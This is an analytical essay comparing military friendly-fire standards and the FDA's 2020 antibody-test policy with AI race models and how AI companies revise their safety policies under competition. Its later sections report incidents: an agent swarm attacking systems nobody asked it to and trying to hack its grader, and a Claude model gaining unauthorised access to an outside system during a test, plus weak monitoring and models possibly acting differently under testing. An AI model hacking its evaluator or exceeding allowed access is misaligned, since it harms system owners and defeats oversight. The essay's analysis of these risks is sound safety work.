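The Vietnam figures are low estimates, because they include only wounds from weapons the enemy almost certainly did not have. The surveys also cover particular units and battles, so they cannot give a rate for a whole war. A Canadian study of Operation Veritable, an Allied offensive of early 1945, attributed 7 to 21 percent of Allied casualties to friendly artillery. In The Dupuy Institute's *A Friendly Fire Discussion* (2025), the historian Dermot Rooney settles on about 15 percent, not far below the 19 percent attributed to German small arms.

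Commanders knowingly accepted some of this. Infantry attacking behind an artillery barrage had to stay close to the shells, or the defenders would return to their machine guns before the attackers arrived. A battalion operations officer who served in Vietnam said that he and others accepted up to 5 percent casualties from their own guns. He reasoned that losing 5 percent to friendly shells and 5 percent to the enemy was better than losing 15 percent to an enemy whom the guns had not suppressed. Soldiers rarely state how much error they would tolerate and why. In this case, the infantry who risked being hit by friendly shells were also the ones the barrage was meant to protect.

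The 1991 share looked high partly because the Iraqis killed so few Americans. Causes other than friendly fire killed 113 Americans in combat. If they had killed ten times as many, the same 35 friendly-fire deaths would have been 3 percent of the total, and the old rule of thumb would have seemed about right. This example exaggerates the effect, because a harder war would also have produced more friendly fire. But the percentage can rise steeply without soldiers becoming more careless.

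Investigators could also prove what had happened. Only American forces used tank shells containing depleted uranium, which left traces on the vehicles they hit. In earlier wars, such proof depended on luck. After a night battle off Guadalcanal in 1942, the crew of the cruiser Atlanta found 19 shell holes stained with green dye, which another American cruiser used to mark where its shots fell. Without the dye, they would probably have blamed the Japanese. In Vietnam, the Army filed friendly-fire deaths under headings such as "misadventure", which made them hard to count even when people knew the cause.

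### What the Pentagon did after the Gulf War

The services had tried to prevent these deaths before the ground war began. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Friendly Fire* (1991) reports that they marked vehicles with fluorescent orange panels, painted symbols and more than 15,000 small infrared beacons, and that the Army rushed over 7,500 satellite navigation sets to the Gulf. In July 1991 the Pentagon judged such measures "only marginally effective", then began changing training and doctrine. The Army started sending stray friendly vehicles into exercises so that crews could practise not shooting them, and began work on an electronic system for identifying tanks.

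Some officers warned against making the standards too strict. Lieutenant General Martin Brandtner, director of operations for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that a slower, more careful advance would have led to more deaths overall. The Office of Technology Assessment took this argument seriously but noted that many of the shooters in 1991 had been in no immediate danger. American tanks could see and fire much farther than Iraqi ones, so their crews could often have waited for another look. The office therefore suggested considering stricter rules for wars in which American forces had such an advantage. The firing formula leads to the same conclusion when waiting is safe.

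Aircraft had carried IFF since the Second World War, but tanks had nothing similar, and many did not even have a compass. The office's other main advice to Congress was that programmes to protect ground troops would need special support for several years just to catch up. Congress also had to choose between an imperfect identification system within five years and a better one in seven or more.

In May 1996 a task force of the Defense Science Board (1996) reported that there was "no crisis" in combat identification and that budgets needed no major change. It agreed that ground troops had the most serious shortage of identification equipment. The Army had picked a candidate, a radio system that would let one vehicle query another, but it was still in development and nobody had committed money to buy it. The task force thought this system would be the best choice if the Pentagon had to decide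 immediately, but it recommended further trials because the decision could wait.

The Pentagon was spending more readily on identifying aircraft. Friendly fire had hit no Allied aircraft in 1991, yet about half of the planned identification budget, over $300 million, was for the IFF system that aircraft and ships used. The largest item, $216 million, would give 450 F/A-18 fighters the equipment to question other aircraft. The Defense Science Board suspected that the Gulf War's strict rules had prompted this purchase. Before firing at an aircraft, a pilot had to establish that it gave no friendly reply, obtain positive evidence that it was hostile and get confirmation from another source. F/A-18 crews could not meet these requirements, so commanders kept them out of the air-to-air battle. The strict rules had created demand for better identification mainly among the pilots they kept from firing,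 and the soldiers who had come under friendly fire were still waiting for it.

The task force had good reasons for its calm. In an Army review of 58 friendly-fire incidents from earlier wars, misidentification was the main cause of 26 percent and poor coordination of 45 percent. At the Army's desert training centre, analysts judged that crews could have avoided five-sixths of the cases they studied if they had known where other friendly units or vehicles were. Better navigation and communications might therefore save more lives than an identification device, and the Pentagon was spending 10 to 20 times as much on them.

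The task force also described air defence tests from the early 1990s that put fighters and missile batteries in the same airspace. The simulated fratricide rate exceeded 30 percent in some cases. The task force considered this too high to take literally, since the crews had not practised the concept. But it acknowledged that commanders could keep air defences under tight control in 1991 because no serious Iraqi air threat appeared. It had also heard that the military's IFF "does not function very well", with conflicting explanations. It advised the Pentagon to make the existing equipment work and to put off major improvements. Nine years later, after two Patriot shootdowns, the encrypted IFF still had not been properly fixed.

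The 1996 task force called identification a safety problem and wrote that "when accidents occur, there tends to be an uproar", after which interest often fades. It wanted steadier attention and asked for another $25 million a year, mostly for joint tests and analysis. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, friendly fire caused 19 of about 109 American combat deaths, or 17 percent. With numbers this small, the fall from 24 percent could be due to chance.

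### Antibody tests in the spring of 2020

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a civilian agency that regulates medical tests, went through a similar cycle in seven weeks and published figures for the errors it would accept. In an emergency, it can authorise a test on weaker evidence than usual if the test "may be effective" and its likely benefits outweigh its risks.

At the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, the FDA was, if anything, too strict. For weeks, the government's own test for current infection did not work in many laboratories, and the FDA had authorised no other, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022). Infected people went undetected, the medical equivalent of a missed threat. Officials then relaxed the requirements to get more tests into use.

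On 16 March 2020 the FDA went further with antibody tests, which look in the blood for signs of past infection. A company could sell one without FDA review if it had checked the test itself and notified the agency. The number of manufacturers that had done so rose from 37 at the end of March to 164 a month later, according to BioSpace's *Concerns Over Open-Door Policy for COVID-19 Tests Cited in New FDA Letter*.

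Anand Shah and Jeff Shuren, two senior FDA officials, explained the reasoning that May in *Insight into FDA's Revised Policy on Antibody Tests*. These tests were not meant to diagnose a current infection, so a wrong result seemed less dangerous, and researchers urgently needed to know how far the virus had spread. The policy was also meant to limit testing to certified laboratories with the skill to check a product.

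Companies and politicians were less cautious about the tests. Some sellers falsely claimed FDA approval, and public figures promoted the tests as a way for people to prove they were immune and return to work. Laredo, Texas, spent $500,000 on tests that it mistakenly believed would detect current infections. The seller advertised a specificity of 97 percent, meaning that 97 of every 100 people without antibodies would correctly test negative. The real figure was close to 20 percent, according to *Antibody (Serology) Tests for COVID-19* (West, Kobokovich and colleagues, 2021). Britain, Spain, Slovakia and Denmark also bought large numbers of faulty tests.

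On 4 May the FDA began requiring manufacturers to apply for authorisation and submit their data within ten working days. It set a minimum specificity of 95 percent and a minimum sensitivity, the share of people with antibodies whom the test detects, of 90 percent. By the start of June four European countries had published their own minimums. *Meta-analysis of the clinical performance of commercial SARS-CoV-2 nucleic acid and antibody tests* reports that three of them required a specificity of 98 percent and the fourth required 98.5 percent.

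The difference between 95 and 98 percent is larger than it looks. Suppose 1,000 people take a test that detects 45 of the 50 who have had the virus.

| Specificity | False positives | Share of positive results that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (close to Laredo's test) | 760 | 94% |
| 95% (FDA minimum) | about 48 | 51% |
| 98% (minimum in three European countries) | 19 | 30% |

This is the base-rate problem that air defence crews face when nearly everything in the sky is friendly. Shah and Shuren themselves warned that where few people had been infected, even a good test might give as many false results as true ones, and they suggested that some people might need two tests.

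The FDA's minimum was also less certain than it looked, because a manufacturer had to try its test on only 75 negative samples. A test that wrongly flagged three of them would pass with a specificity of 96 percent, but its true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 11 percent. Even so, the new policy removed the worst products. West and colleagues report that by the spring of 2021 the FDA had banned the distribution of 240 antibody tests that had entered the market without review. The tests it had authorised by November 2020 had an estimated specificity of about 95 to 100 percent, according to *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus*. But the agency did not recall bad tests that companies had already sold.

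In 2021 Shuren and a colleague, Timothy Stenzel, wrote in the New England Journal of Medicine that the policy "was flawed" and that, with hindsight, they would not have allowed any antibody test onto the market without review. They acknowledged that other factors might have contributed to the flood of bad tests, but wrote that "our March 16 policy allowed it to happen", as quoted in Quartz's *The FDA regrets flooding the market with Covid-19 antibody tests*. Few of the military institutions in the earlier cases have been as direct about the flaws in a standard they set themselves.

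### What separates tightening from loosening

These institutions mostly changed their standards to avoid whichever error had last hurt people they were responsible for, so a loss could make them either more or less ready to fire. After Allied gunners killed Allied paratroops over Sicily, commanders restricted the guns. The Navy told its captains to defend themselves sooner after an Iraqi missile killed American sailors on the Stark, but it did not change its rules after the Vincennes killed 290 people, none of them American.

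It also helps if one authority is responsible for both errors. Eisenhower was responsible for the men in the transports and the men on the ships below, so he could not protect one group by ignoring the other. The infantry who followed a barrage were an even clearer case, because the same men faced both risks. They accepted a high rate of friendly fire. Harm to one's own side does not always lead to stricter rules, because a looser rule sometimes saves more of one's own men.

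Institutions can correct only the errors they notice. Uranium traces and light enemy fire made friendly fire conspicuous in 1991, whereas far more such deaths probably went unnoticed among the losses of the Second World War. A force is most likely to notice its false positives in an easy war, when it can most easily be careful, and least likely to notice them in a desperate one. Mistakes that kill outsiders may go unnoticed in either kind of war, because the institution has less reason to count them. With antibody tests, the decisive evidence came from outside the companies, when government laboratories started checking the products.

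An institution's willingness to adopt a stricter standard depends less on the urgency of the threat than on how much protection it would lose, which can be very little even in a severe crisis. The FDA tightened its policy while Covid-19 was still killing more than a thousand Americans a day, and the other stricter rule came at the time of the Normandy landings. Neither change did much to weaken the defence. Antibody tests did not stop infections, and by May the FDA had authorised 12 of them, so laboratories had alternatives. A regulator would find it much harder to withdraw the only test that could detect a current infection, even if it was a poor one.

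A cheap remedy reduces that loss further. Paint, smoke and fluorescent panels reduced fratricide without letting more attackers through. It was harder to win support for the equipment for ground vehicles, because the Pentagon expected to equip about 14,000 vehicles and would have to persuade its allies to buy compatible equipment. But low cost is not enough if nobody feels responsible. American tank crews went to war in 1991 without compasses, even though a compass costs very little compared with a tank.

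An end date is the condition with the least evidence. FDA officials had "planned to revisit this policy after authorizing several serology tests", according to MD+DI's *FDA lays out flaws made initial antibody testing guidance*. That plan may have made it easier to change course, but reports of fraud and questions from Congress were also pushing them to do so. The agency's emergency authorisations expire when the government ends the relevant emergency declaration, and the FDA can revoke them earlier, but its decision to let companies skip authorisation altogether had no formal limit. Congress's auditors later recommended that the FDA adopt a defined policy for when it relaxes enforcement, MedTech Dive reported.

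A deadline forces officials to review a relaxed standard, but they can still renew it. In August 2020, three months after the FDA tightened its rules for commercial antibody tests, the health department stopped requiring FDA review of tests that laboratories develop for their own use. In March 2021 the FDA lowered its minimum for combined sensitivity from 90 to 87 percent, provided that the manufacturer had tested enough samples. The second change is easier to defend, because the FDA accepted slightly lower sensitivity in exchange for better evidence that the measured figure was accurate.

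## AI safety standards under competition

The FDA could tighten its rules for antibody tests without falling behind a rival regulator. AI companies write most of their own safety standards while competing to build the most capable systems, and a company that tests for longer than the others may lose customers, staff and investors. These companies are not under military attack, so the lessons from weapons apply to them only if competitive pressure affects the errors they accept in a similar way.

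### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this competition as a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c*, uniformly distributed between 0 and a maximum μ. The team then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

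A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 0, a team does not mind who wins, and at 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability μ determines how much skill matters relative to skipping precautions. When μ is small, a weak team can win by skipping them.

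Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, μ is also 1, and neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and every AI works, so each has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety to 0.9, it wins 59.5 percent of the time. Its AI now fails in a tenth of those cases, but its expected payoff still rises to 0.536. The other team has the same reason to cut, and both keep cutting until they reach 0.5. If one team then cut to 0.4, it would again win 59.5 percent of the time, but its expected payoff would fall from 0.25 to 0.238.

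Neither team can now gain by changing its own choice alone, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. Half of all races end in disaster, and each team expects half of what it would have got if both had stayed completely safe. With *n* teams, each team's safety level is

s = μ / (e × n)

up to a maximum of 1. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the cut also adds risk in the 1/*n* of races the team would have won anyway. The formula gives the safety level at which the gain and the loss are equal.

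A team that knows only its own capability takes precautions if it is strong and takes risks if it is weak. If all teams know each other's capabilities, the size of the leader's lead limits how careful it can be. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, because the runner-up would then have to drop all precautions to draw level. If the leader chose a higher safety level, the runner-up could overtake it while keeping some precautions, and so still have some chance of success.

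The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive. Except in the third row, μ is 1.

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

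In the model, less enmity between teams and a greater role for skill always reduce the danger. Adding teams usually increases it, but can reduce it when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. For example, when μ (the importance of skill) is 5 and enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 percent with two teams and about 1 percent with five, because the best of five teams is probably very capable and takes few risks.

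Nobody knows the real values of μ or *e*, so these percentages aren't forecasts. In the model, information about capability increases danger, which is awkward for anyone who wants AI companies to be more open. But the teams in the model can't check each other's precautions. Such checks could support an agreement to stay safe, which would double both teams' payoff in the example.

### Models with different assumptions

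A team in this model loses everything if a hated rival wins. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model to developers who promise to give away part of any enormous profits they make. Such promises might improve safety. In a simpler version of the idea, if each of the two teams in the example promised the other a quarter of its winnings, and each believed the other, their safety level would rise from 0.5 to 0.75.

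The length of the race also matters. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which careful developers spend more and progress more slowly than careless ones. If the finish is near, the careless developers win and society is worse off. If it is far off, society can sometimes gain from more risk-taking, so a blanket safety rule could do harm. But the model is a poor guide to disasters that hurt everyone, because it assumes that a careless developer endangers only itself.

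*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that competitors race however large the shared catastrophe would be. Suppose launching first is worth 10, and a launch by any company has a 10 percent chance of doing 1,000 units of harm to everyone. A company that launches expects a payoff of −90. If it waits and its rival launches, it expects −100. Launching is better by 10, and it would still be better by 10 if the harm were a million units, because the company expects to face that danger either way.

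This result depends on the rival launching whatever the company does. If waiting gave even a one in five chance that the rival would wait too, the company would expect −80 from waiting, and waiting would be better. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is not in a country's own interest, because it makes opponents more likely to race and its benefits may be smaller than people think. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of what people can.) *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much one side's restraint affects the other's, which no model can settle.

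*Racing to Ruin* (2026) models a developer choosing when to launch an AI. An AI that earns a steady income is worth that income divided by the sum of the interest rate and the yearly chance of ruin. If both are 5 percent, the AI is worth ten years' income. If a year's delay cut the chance of ruin to 1 percent, the AI would be worth nearly 17 years' income, far more than enough to make up for the wait. A developer with no rivals would therefore wait without being told to, but it might not if someone else could take that income in the meantime.

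Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks competition can also push standards up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few such messages. In the race model, attracting better recruits would reduce the speed a team loses by taking precautions. If it made up for a quarter of that loss, the two teams' safety level would rise from 0.5 to 0.67. Amodei is describing his own company's strategy, though, and he accepts that the race to the bottom is "very real".

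### How companies have changed their standards

In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

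These conditions are stricter than those for the Pentagon's autonomous weapons waiver, which officials can use without telling the public. But the company that wants the exception decides whether it has met the conditions. The argument for the exception is much stronger for some dangers than for others. If a rival's model already gives terrorists usable instructions for a weapon, a second model that does the same may add little risk, because they need only one. But a second system that might escape its developer's control adds its own risk, however careless the rival was. If two such systems each have a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, the total chance is almost 2 percent.

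Anthropic's policy has changed more. In 2023 the company promised to pause training whenever a model's capabilities exceeded what its safety measures could handle, except in extreme emergencies. A year later it added that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, since Anthropic would then add little to the risk. In that case, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to act.

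In May 2025 Anthropic was about to apply a stricter security standard to its next model, Claude Opus 4. Eight days before releasing the model, it narrowed the standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. The timing looks bad, but the company was also applying the standard as a precaution, before it had established that the model was dangerous enough to need it. A count of policy changes would include the narrowing but miss the early application.

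The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise not to train a more capable model unless it had adequate safety measures in advance. It also separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It still intended to delay development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. That condition closely resembles the race model in which everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader can take precautions only because it is ahead.

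Besides competition, Anthropic cited the difficulty of testing. It said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and later events support this. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the company's assessment of how far its models could automate AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of July 2026 were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A company can hardly keep a promise to stop at a threshold if it can't tell whether its models have crossed it. But replacing the threshold with the company's own judgment leaves more room for competition to influence the conclusion.

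The policy kept changing, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. The February revision introduced these regular reports, which give outsiders far more to criticise than the old promise did.

Companies can also lower a standard without changing its wording, by allowing less time for testing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to assess its newest models, whereas GPT-4's testers had six months. One GPT-4 tester said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. That could be true, since a computer can run thousands of standard cases overnight. Automation helps less with faults that testers find by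 trying something unplanned, and the carrier Truman's two-day exercise also left no time for that kind of testing.

### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2025) that the company had held back the first version of Claude for about six months because of doubts about its safety. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, before Claude was on sale.

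On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. He said that no incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted the delay, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he would extend the delay if necessary. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining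 to January* (Rojas, 2026).

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate how long Anthropic's delay of one training run puts off the arrival of dangerous capabilities. The median estimate is two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is small because Anthropic did not stop its research.

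Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies "are rarely more than a few months apart". He and the forecasters may both be right, because he is considering Anthropic's commercial lead and they are estimating when AI will become dangerous. If the lead is three months, releasing a product six weeks late gives up half of it. The date when AI becomes dangerous depends more on research, which continues during the delay. Anthropic may therefore have given up a lot commercially while postponing that date only slightly. The six weeks could still be valuable if its staff use them to fix the security of the weights, which is useful regardless of when AI becomes dangerous.

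Anthropic's other new measure, a waiting period, may do more. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable models. Lifland estimates that if this continued throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. During each wait, researchers would work with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

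Outsiders can't easily confirm that the delay was a sacrifice. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished one training cycle and would now spend the time and computing power on the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Evaluators working inside the company could settle this by checking the original schedule, and Anthropic has begun to let some in.

The delay also fits poorly with the military cases, in which institutions mostly became stricter after losing their own people. Two months earlier, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had cited an accident at another company as a reason to slow down. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the program grading their work. The accident hurt no one and did little economic damage, but Amodei argued that every leading company should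 act as if it had happened to them. This would be like a navy changing its own rules because a foreign ship had nearly hit an airliner.

Others in the industry want limits that bind everyone. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support international work on ways to control the pace of AI development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *How to pace the US frontier*, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think this would help but that companies could game it (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026). For example, a developer could build a very capable model that never used the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text worse, so its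 perplexity would understate its capability. The race model suggests why people inside these companies might want a shared limit even if they would not adopt one alone.

### What carries over from weapons

A company deciding whether to release a model faces the same kind of choice as a battery crew. Its tests can flag a harmless model as dangerous, which is a false positive, or pass a dangerous one, which is a missed threat. But competition pushes in the opposite direction from a missile attack. It makes false positives more harmful, because a needless delay gives rivals time to catch up, so a company will want stronger evidence before it holds a model back.

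Suppose that releasing a dangerous model does 1,000 times as much harm as needlessly delaying a safe one. The company should then hold back any model with more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dangerous. If competition makes a needless delay ten times as harmful, the limit rises to about 1 in 100, even though the evidence about the model hasn't changed. This reasoning carries over well from war to AI competition, since it requires only that both errors do harm and that competition changes how much harm one of them does.

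The company may also ignore harm to other people when it decides how much risk to accept, as a battery commander might ignore the risk to someone else's aircraft. In the race model, a disaster gives every team a payoff of 0, however many outsiders it kills. Shareholders also can't lose more than they invested. Ignoring outsiders is a serious problem for errors such as a cyberattack on a hospital. It matters less for a catastrophe that would kill the developers and their families too, although in the race model, teams that dread a disaster can still take large risks.

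Past success can also create too much trust, as it did with Patriot after 1991. In a close parallel from METR's work on Anthropic's models, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. Their main reason in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* was that the models were not capable enough to cause one, and they gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training.

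If they are right, a year without a catastrophe is little evidence of how later models will behave, just as a year on weapons hold was little evidence of Patriot's accuracy. Anthropic uses experience with its earlier models as one argument that the newer ones have no severe hidden misalignment. It also acknowledges, as a limitation of its assessment, that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, a fuller warning than the Army gave Patriot crews. Limited capability is also becoming a weaker reason for reassurance. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the capabilities relevant to AI research are both improving and getting harder to measure.

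### A rival's lead is not an incoming missile

An AI company that falls behind should find its standards easier to maintain than a military force that is losing people every day. The company sees a rival's test scores and a fall in its own sales, while a commander who waits too long may see people killed.

Amodei would object that delay causes deaths. He writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent 1 percent of those deaths, a six-week delay would mean about 70,000 more deaths, and a delay of two and a half days about 4,000. These deaths belong in the calculation, but their number would be the same if Anthropic had no competitors. They justify speed in general, while the pressure a company feels comes from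 rivals that are about to overtake it.

Fear of a reckless rival is a better argument for speed, and it has no close equivalent in air defence. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested, as an illustration, that Amodei might see an 80 percent chance of a good outcome if Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly and a 60 percent chance if someone else does. On those numbers, stopping alone would be a bad bet, but slowing down could still make sense. If it raised Anthropic's own chance of a good outcome to 90 percent, it would be worthwhile unless it also created more than a one in three chance of losing the lead. The weakness of this reasoning is that every company can apply it to the others. A battery crew can check afterwards whether the missile was real, but a company rarely finds out whether its competitor would have been as careless as it feared.

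### Errors that may stay hidden

Some AI errors are much harder to notice than a dud torpedo clanging against a hull or an airliner failing to arrive. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to someone else's computer system in January 2026 during a test of its hacking skills, and the company did not find out until August.

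The test's builders had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but had mistakenly connected it to the internet. Anthropic had already searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases and disclosed three on 30 July. That search missed a group of transcripts, and staff came across the fourth case while collecting material for METR. They then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those and found nothing else as serious.

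The company took about seven months to find this error, even though it left a written record and a victim. An AI that quietly did poor work on safety research might leave no victim to complain. Using Claude to check Claude also has the same problem as the two Patriot radars near Karbala, because a reviewer that shares the original model's blind spot is not an independent check.

Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's evidence was "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Suppose that such an assessment would find a low risk in 90 percent of cases where the risk was low and in 70 percent of cases where it was high. A reader who initially saw a 20 percent chance that the risk was high should still see a chance of about 16 percent after a reassuring result. Based on examples that Anthropic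 had withheld from the public version, the three reviewers also concluded that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. METR had much wider access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), but this time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Competition can therefore hide errors as well as encourage them. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, but readers can't check much of the reasoning behind them.

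AI developers can keep a complete record of what a model wrote and run the same situation a thousand times. This gives them a great advantage over the Navy's investigators, who could not replay the seven minutes aboard the Vincennes. Amodei calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" for learning how AI goes wrong. The advantage depends on someone knowing which records to examine, and on the model behaving the same way when it detects signs that it is being tested.

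### Errors that nobody can correct

The armed forces survived Patriot's fatal errors in 2003 and could still change how they used the weapon. Some AI errors might not leave that opportunity. Nobody can recall a model's weights once thieves have copied them, and Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like OpenAI's but more capable could take over much of the internet.

How much this matters depends on how likely the early accidents are to be beyond repair. If a company tightens its standards only after three accidents, and each has a 5 percent chance of being beyond repair, there is about a 14 percent chance that at least one of them will be. If the chance were 0.1 percent per accident, learning from experience would be reasonably safe. The OpenAI swarm and Anthropic's four cases were all repairable, and both companies' mistakes gave the rest of the industry useful warnings. This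 is evidence for a gradual path, but it comes from models that, on METR's account, could not have caused a catastrophe.

The weapons record gives reason to expect that AI companies will relax standards that slow them down, but much less reason to expect that they will fix the resulting problems in time. Militaries were able to correct their systems because the errors were visible and they had a second chance. Companies building advanced AI may not see their errors or get another chance to fix them.

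### Four predictions

Competition will probably limit how long any company slows down alone. Anthropic will therefore start pretraining its delayed model by 31 March 2027, unless a law, an agreement with its rivals or a serious accident intervenes. Abandoning the run for safety reasons would also count against this prediction.

By the end of 2027, at least one of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind will change its published safety policy to require less testing or weaker safeguards for a given level of capability, citing competitors' behaviour or the need for speed. If none does, or if they weaken their policies only for technical reasons, competitive pressure is weaker than the race models imply.

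After the shootdowns by the Vincennes and the Gettysburg, the Navy improved its equipment and training but did not publicly demand stronger evidence before firing. AI companies will probably respond to accidents in a similar way. In at least two of the next three cases where one of those three companies reports that its model broke into an outside system, the company will announce better containment or monitoring within six months, but no stricter conditions for releasing models.

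The last prediction is that by the end of 2027, at least one of the same companies will disclose another break-in by its own model that its staff did not notice for more than six months. If the companies search their records as widely as Anthropic did in 2026 and find only recent cases, that would be good evidence that hidden errors come to light sooner than the January case suggests. If they stop searching, a lack of disclosures would not be evidence either way.
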